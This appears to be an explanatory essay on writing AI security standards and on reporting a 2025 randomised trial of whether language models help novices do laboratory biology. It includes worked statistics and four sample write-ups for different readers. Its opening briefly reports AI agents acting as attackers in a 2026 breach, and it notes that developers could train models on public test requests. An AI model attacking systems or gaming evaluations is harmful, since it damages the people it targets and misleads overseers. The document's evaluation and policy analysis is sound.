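The standard's scope is already a limitation. DSIT restricted its project to security risks to AI systems and excluded risks from them, so the standard largely doesn't cover the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which AI agents were the attackers. ETSI had adopted the standard seven months earlier. One provision requires developers to keep development environments separate and limit access to them, but assessors could disagree about whether it covers a hacking test.

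A committee can handle changing tests in three main ways:

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a threshold | The model shall refuse at least 990 of the 1,000 requests in Annex A. | Assessors agree on the result | Developers can train on the requests, and new attacks are missing |
| Fix a process | Before each major release, independent testers shall attack the model for 20 working days, and the developer shall record every success. | It still works when attacks change | A company can hire weak testers, or release the model whatever they find |
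| Refer to a test document | The model shall pass the tests in the edition of document X that was current six months before release. | New tests don't require a new standard | Companies face a moving target, and fewer people control the contents |

A threshold suits properties that don't depend on an attacker's ingenuity. The rule that every hash must match can stay the same for years, as long as SHA-256 remains secure. A pass mark for refusing dangerous requests would become unreliable once the 1,000 requests were public, because a model might refuse all of them and still comply with a new one.

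ETSI's standard mostly requires processes. Developers have to manage risks, keep inventories and test models before release, but they almost never have to reach a particular result. Agreed methods were also partly lacking. The draft code recommended red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but DSIT scaled back the testing provisions after respondents found them too prescriptive. DSIT also noted that no international framework for red teaming existed.

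A process can also be so flexible that outsiders learn little from its results. NIST's draft AI 200-2, for instance, describes a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own objectives. Such a method will probably outlast any benchmark, but two companies that follow it faithfully may test different things, and a regulator could not then compare their results. The EU Code of Practice reduces this problem by requiring each company to set its pass mark in advance, though pass marks can still differ between companies.

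EN 304 223 also refers to TS 104 216 for guidance on assessing whether a system meets its provisions. The reference is undated, so it always means the latest version, and ETSI can update the tests without revising the standard. The reference is also only informative, so a company can claim to follow the standard without using TS 104 216.

A compulsory reference would make the tests binding, but it would also create problems. A company could meet the standard one day and fail it the next because a committee had published a new edition. If the standard carried a legal presumption, the committee would also be changing the law's effect without the Commission's review. A dated reference avoids these problems, but the tests would again stay fixed until the standard is updated. The six-month delay in the table is a compromise that gives companies time to prepare but lets them ignore an attack that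 became known in the meantime.

For most AI tests, it seems best to split the requirements between two documents. The standard would require companies to test, use independent testers and keep records, while a shorter document would list the attacks and pass marks. Somebody would have to pay to update the shorter document every few months. If the money ran out, companies would go on passing old tests, which would be worse than having a rule that only required a testing process, because the results would look like current measurements.

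Committees also need to know whether a provision works. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a report by the economist Julia Lane, who found that standards bodies often develop AI standards without a formal way to measure their adoption or effects. She proposes stating a standard's goals in advance, measuring the results and revising the standard. DSIT planned to monitor the uptake and effectiveness of its Code. For the provision on training data, a useful measure would be how often developers could use their records to find poisoned files after a warning.

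## One finding written for four readers

A researcher who has used a study to draft a clause for a standards committee may also have to explain it to a regulator, a legislator and the public. The four texts will differ in length and detail, and they can easily end up supporting different conclusions. A recent trial of AI models in a biology laboratory is a good test case because it is easy to summarize wrongly, either as "models do not help" or as "models raise success by 40%".

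### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research nonprofit. The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, and they worked on five tasks without instruction. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

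The researchers registered in advance that their main outcome would be completing all three "core" tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main analysis included the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, which kept the two groups as they had been randomly assigned.

The table takes its differences from Hong and colleagues and most of its rounded success rates from the team's public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

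| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| First core task (cell culture) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
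| Extension task | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Every interval includes zero. The interval for cell culture comes closest to excluding zero, and does exclude it among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). But attendance came after the random assignment, so the models may have influenced who stayed. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks.

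The study divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead on 21 of them. Those 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a later step in a task has passed all the earlier ones.

### "Models do not help"

On the main outcome, 4 of 77 people succeeded with models and 5 of 76 without. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points.

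Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7.5 points, so the interval runs from about −9 to 6 points. Hong and colleagues used a method based on the Wilson interval, which works better for such low rates and gives −9.9 to 6.9.

At the upper end of that interval, models would about double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%, so the trial can't rule out that models help. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have made the model group's rate higher.

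The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. With the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial as sensitive as planned would need about 350 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6%.

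The trial should still have lowered confidence that models would turn many novices into competent laboratory workers by mid-2025. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted a 15-point gap in success rates (12% versus 27%), and the interval excludes a gap that large.

### "Models raise success by 40%"

This claim comes from a post-hoc analysis, which the researchers added after seeing the results. They fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks to estimate how difficult each task was, how skilled each participant was and how much the AI models helped with each task. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses data from the other tasks.

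For a typical task of this kind, the analysis estimates that novices with AI models succeed 1.42 times as often as those with only the internet. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 (26% less often) to 2.62 (162% more often). If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that there is none.

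The 40% claim leaves out that range. It also covers only a single hypothetical task, but readers will probably apply it to the whole project. Someone might cube 1.42 to account for three tasks and conclude that models nearly triple success. The same analysis gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Multiplying across tasks doesn't work for the raw rates either. Active Site explains the low rate of success on all three tasks as the product of the probabilities of completing each one. For the internet group, that product would be about 1%, but the observed rate was 6.6%. People who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely to succeed at the others.

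The estimate of 1.32 is above 1, even though the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, because the analysis draws on the separate tasks, most of which went slightly better with models. How far to trust the estimate depends on whether the models' effects are similar across tasks. They may not be, since participants got useful instructions for cell culture but often got wrong answers on the second core task. By coincidence, 2.62 is also the upper limit of the interval for the 0.79, so an author who copies "up to 2.62 times" has to check which result it belongs to.

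Milder versions of both mistakes have appeared in print. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the models provided "no significant uplift". Statisticians will read "significant" correctly, but many other readers will take it to mean "important". Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* puts a secondary outcome in its headline and leaves out the 55% who succeeded without models.

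### What later studies add

Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), calls the result a mid-2025 snapshot that covers a single threat, and recommends new trials about every six months. Four leading models came out during the original trial.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect on computer-based work. Ten people without a science background and 47 with science and programming experience worked on eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for some tasks. The study reports "substantial" uplift over internet use. According to Hindustan Times, novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts had averaged 22%. The latest models scored at least 55% on their own, so novices may get only part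 of what a model could tell them.

A legislator could hear about "substantial uplift" and "no significant uplift" in the same week. The two results are compatible because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary, therefore interprets the two studies together.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks for the second core task, which begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group who requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and according to the notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56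 are counted. Poor advice may therefore explain some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill, although people with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction doesn't change the 2025 counts, but it is a strong reason to give the models' date in every version.

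Authors also have to state what a result is compared with. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using a newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. That 1.8-times speed-up is over an older model on a programming task, so it can't be ranked against the 1.42, which compares success rates with and without models.

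Before writing for any of the four readers, an author can settle on one statement that all the versions have to support:

> AI models from mid-2025 are unlikely to increase novices' success rate at the core tasks by more than about 7 percentage points. The trial was too small to show whether the models helped, hindered or made no difference. There were weak signs that they helped modestly with individual tasks.

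The 7 points come from the planned analysis. The post-hoc one would put the limit nearer 9.

### A brief for a legislator's adviser

Suppose that a bill would require AI developers to block dangerous biology requests, and an adviser asks whether the trial makes this clause unnecessary.

> **Illustration 1: brief**
>
> **Can AI models help untrained people do laboratory biology?**
>
> We know of no laboratory trial that has tested this with today's models. In the largest trial of older models, in summer 2025, 4 of 77 novices with AI models and the internet completed the core tasks (5%), compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone (7%).
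>
> Those models are unlikely to have raised the completion rate by more than about 7 percentage points. The trial was too small to show whether they helped, hindered or made no difference. There were weak signs that they helped modestly with individual tasks.
>
> **We recommend that the committee not drop the clause because of this trial**, which neither proves nor disproves the need for it. The committee could fund a repeat with current models. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and an association of AI developers paid part of it.

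The brief keeps both counts and both rates so the adviser can see how few people succeeded. It replaces the 1.42 with "weak signs of modest help" because officials respond strongly to relative changes, and one page is too short to explain why this one is so uncertain.

The age of the models has moved from the study's title to the first sentence because it determines how relevant the trial is to a bill about future models. The recommendation has its own heading because it rests on a judgement about caution that the trial did not test. The cost figure, from the METR post, is there because a legislator can't act on "more research is needed" without a price.

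### An entry in a regulatory filing

Here, a fictional company about to release a model called M4 cites the trial in its Model Report to the EU AI Office.

> **Illustration 2: filing**
>
> **Outside evidence on help for novices in the laboratory**
>
> Hong et al. (2026) reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, that compared novices using AI models and the internet with novices using the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and did not include our model M4. Of the novices with models, 4 of 77 completed all core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 of those without, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a post-hoc analysis, the success rate on a typical single task was 1.42 times as high with models (95% credible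 interval 0.74 to 2.62). For these models, an increase of more than about 7 points in the share of novices completing all core tasks is unlikely, but the trial was too small to show whether the models helped, hindered or made no difference. There were weak signs of modest help with individual tasks. We do not rely on this trial to show that M4 is safe, because M4 is newer and scores higher on biology benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, to which we belong, helped to pay for the trial.

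Only this version includes the 1.42, because a case officer may find the figure in the paper and wonder why the company left it out. The figure appears with its interval and the label "post-hoc". The entry also includes the chance of detecting an effect, so an engineer at the office can judge how much weight to give a null result.

The entry omits the story of the trial and replaces the recommendation to legislators with a "Use" line, which is probably the line the officer needs most. Without that line, a company could cite a reassuring trial of other firms' older models and let the officer assume that it supports the release. The entry would be one item among many, since the EU Code also requires the company's own test results.

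The line on interests goes further than the paper, which declares no competing interests. Hong and colleagues disclose their funders and write that the funders had no authority over the design. They also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with the design. None of this shows bias, but an officer should learn it from the company. The full filing could attach the paper and point out that the researchers lowered the pass mark for the third core task after the trial, though before they knew who was in which group.

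### A comment to a standards committee

The next text comments on an invented draft standard for reporting AI evaluations.

**Illustration 3: comment**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | 6.4, Reporting of studies with human participants |
| Type of comment | Technical |
| Comment and justification | The draft lets a developer report only "no significant uplift". In a trial of mid-2025 models (Hong et al., 2026), 4 of 77 novices completed the core laboratory tasks with AI models and 5 of 76 with internet only. An increase of more than about 7 percentage points is unlikely, but the trial was too small to show whether the models helped, hindered or made no difference. There were weak signs of modest help with individual tasks. |
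| Proposed change | Add: "A developer that cites a comparison of success rates with and without a model shall state the model's version, the tools each group could use, the number of people assigned to each group, the number who succeeded, and the difference in success rates with its 95% confidence interval." Test: the assessor checks that every item is present and recalculates the difference from the counts. |

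The finding now appears in the justification as an example of what the present clause would hide. The proposed sentence doesn't mention biology or this trial, because the standard may be in use long after people have lost interest in both. This version leaves out funding, cost and the post-hoc analysis because they wouldn't help a member decide whether to accept the wording.

The proposed sentence covers only studies that count successes, so it doesn't cover METR's speed-up pilot. A broader phrase such as "shall report uplift appropriately" would cover the pilot, but nobody could check whether a study complied.

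The clause does not stop a developer from running a tiny trial and reporting no difference, and members might object to that. But with 10 people per group, the interval would be so wide that a reader could see how little the trial had shown. A minimum number of people would be harder to justify, because the number needed depends on how often people succeed without the model.

### A public summary

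> **Illustration 4: public summary**
>
> **Did AI help beginners in a biology laboratory?**
>
> Some researchers worry that AI could help people misuse biology. In summer 2025, a team gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to try a set of tasks with low-risk materials. People were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Few people in either group finished the core tasks: 4 of 77 with AI, and 5 of 76 without it. The trial was too small to show whether AI helped, hindered or made no difference. AI would be unlikely to help more than about 7 extra people in every 100 to finish. There were weak signs that it helped modestly with individual tasks. The team tested AI models from mid-2025. We know of no similar trial with newer models, which may give better advice.

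The public summary gives the reason for the trial first, then the design, then the result, because its readers may not know why anyone would run such a trial. The other three readers already know the reason or can look it up. The summary also adds the phrase "low-risk materials", because someone who hears about untrained people in a biology laboratory will reasonably ask whether it was safe.

This version omits the percentages and gives the upper limit as a number of people in every 100. It doesn't use "significant", and it also leaves out words such as "only" and "just", because "only 4 of 77 succeeded with AI" encourages readers to blame the AI for a task that almost everybody failed.

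### Checking the four versions against each other

An author can check consistency by taking each part of the agreed statement and finding it in every version.

| Part of the statement | Brief | Filing | Comment | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 4 of 77, 5 of 76 | Same | Same | Same |
| Likely upper limit | 7 percentage points | 7 points | 7 percentage points | 7 in every 100 people |
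| Direction of the effect | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Individual tasks | Weak signs of modest help | Same | Same | Same |
| Age of the models | Summer 2025, "older ones" | Trial dates, "M4 is newer" | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |

The four versions deliberately repeat the same wording. If one said "weak signs" and another said "promising evidence", a lobbyist could quote whichever made the evidence sound as strong or as weak as they wanted.

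The real publications about this trial show how easily details change from one document to another. The paper reports that 21 of 22 steps favoured the models, while Active Site's summary says 16 of 17 and doesn't explain the difference. The summary also gives the range of uplift as 0.69 to 2.4 times, whereas the paper's abstract gives 0.74 to 2.62. Both ranges are in the paper, but the first is for the three core tasks together and the second is for a typical single task. An official who compared the documents could reasonably think the team had changed its result. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes all 153 participants as undergraduates, though about a fifth were not.

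A table can't show what readers will conclude, so it would be worth giving each version to someone who hasn't seen the others and asking whether the models helped, how large the benefit could plausibly be, and whether the result applies to today's models. All four readers should answer that the trial was inconclusive, that a benefit of more than about 7 extra successes per 100 people is unlikely, and that nobody has tested today's models in this way.

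By this test, the comment is the weakest of the four. It gives the models' date but leaves out that newer models are untested, so its reader might get the last question wrong. Adding "We know of no similar trial with newer models" to the justification would fix that. The filing's extra figure doesn't strengthen its conclusion, because an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with both harm and benefit. With the added sentence, all four versions support the same conclusion at the same strength.
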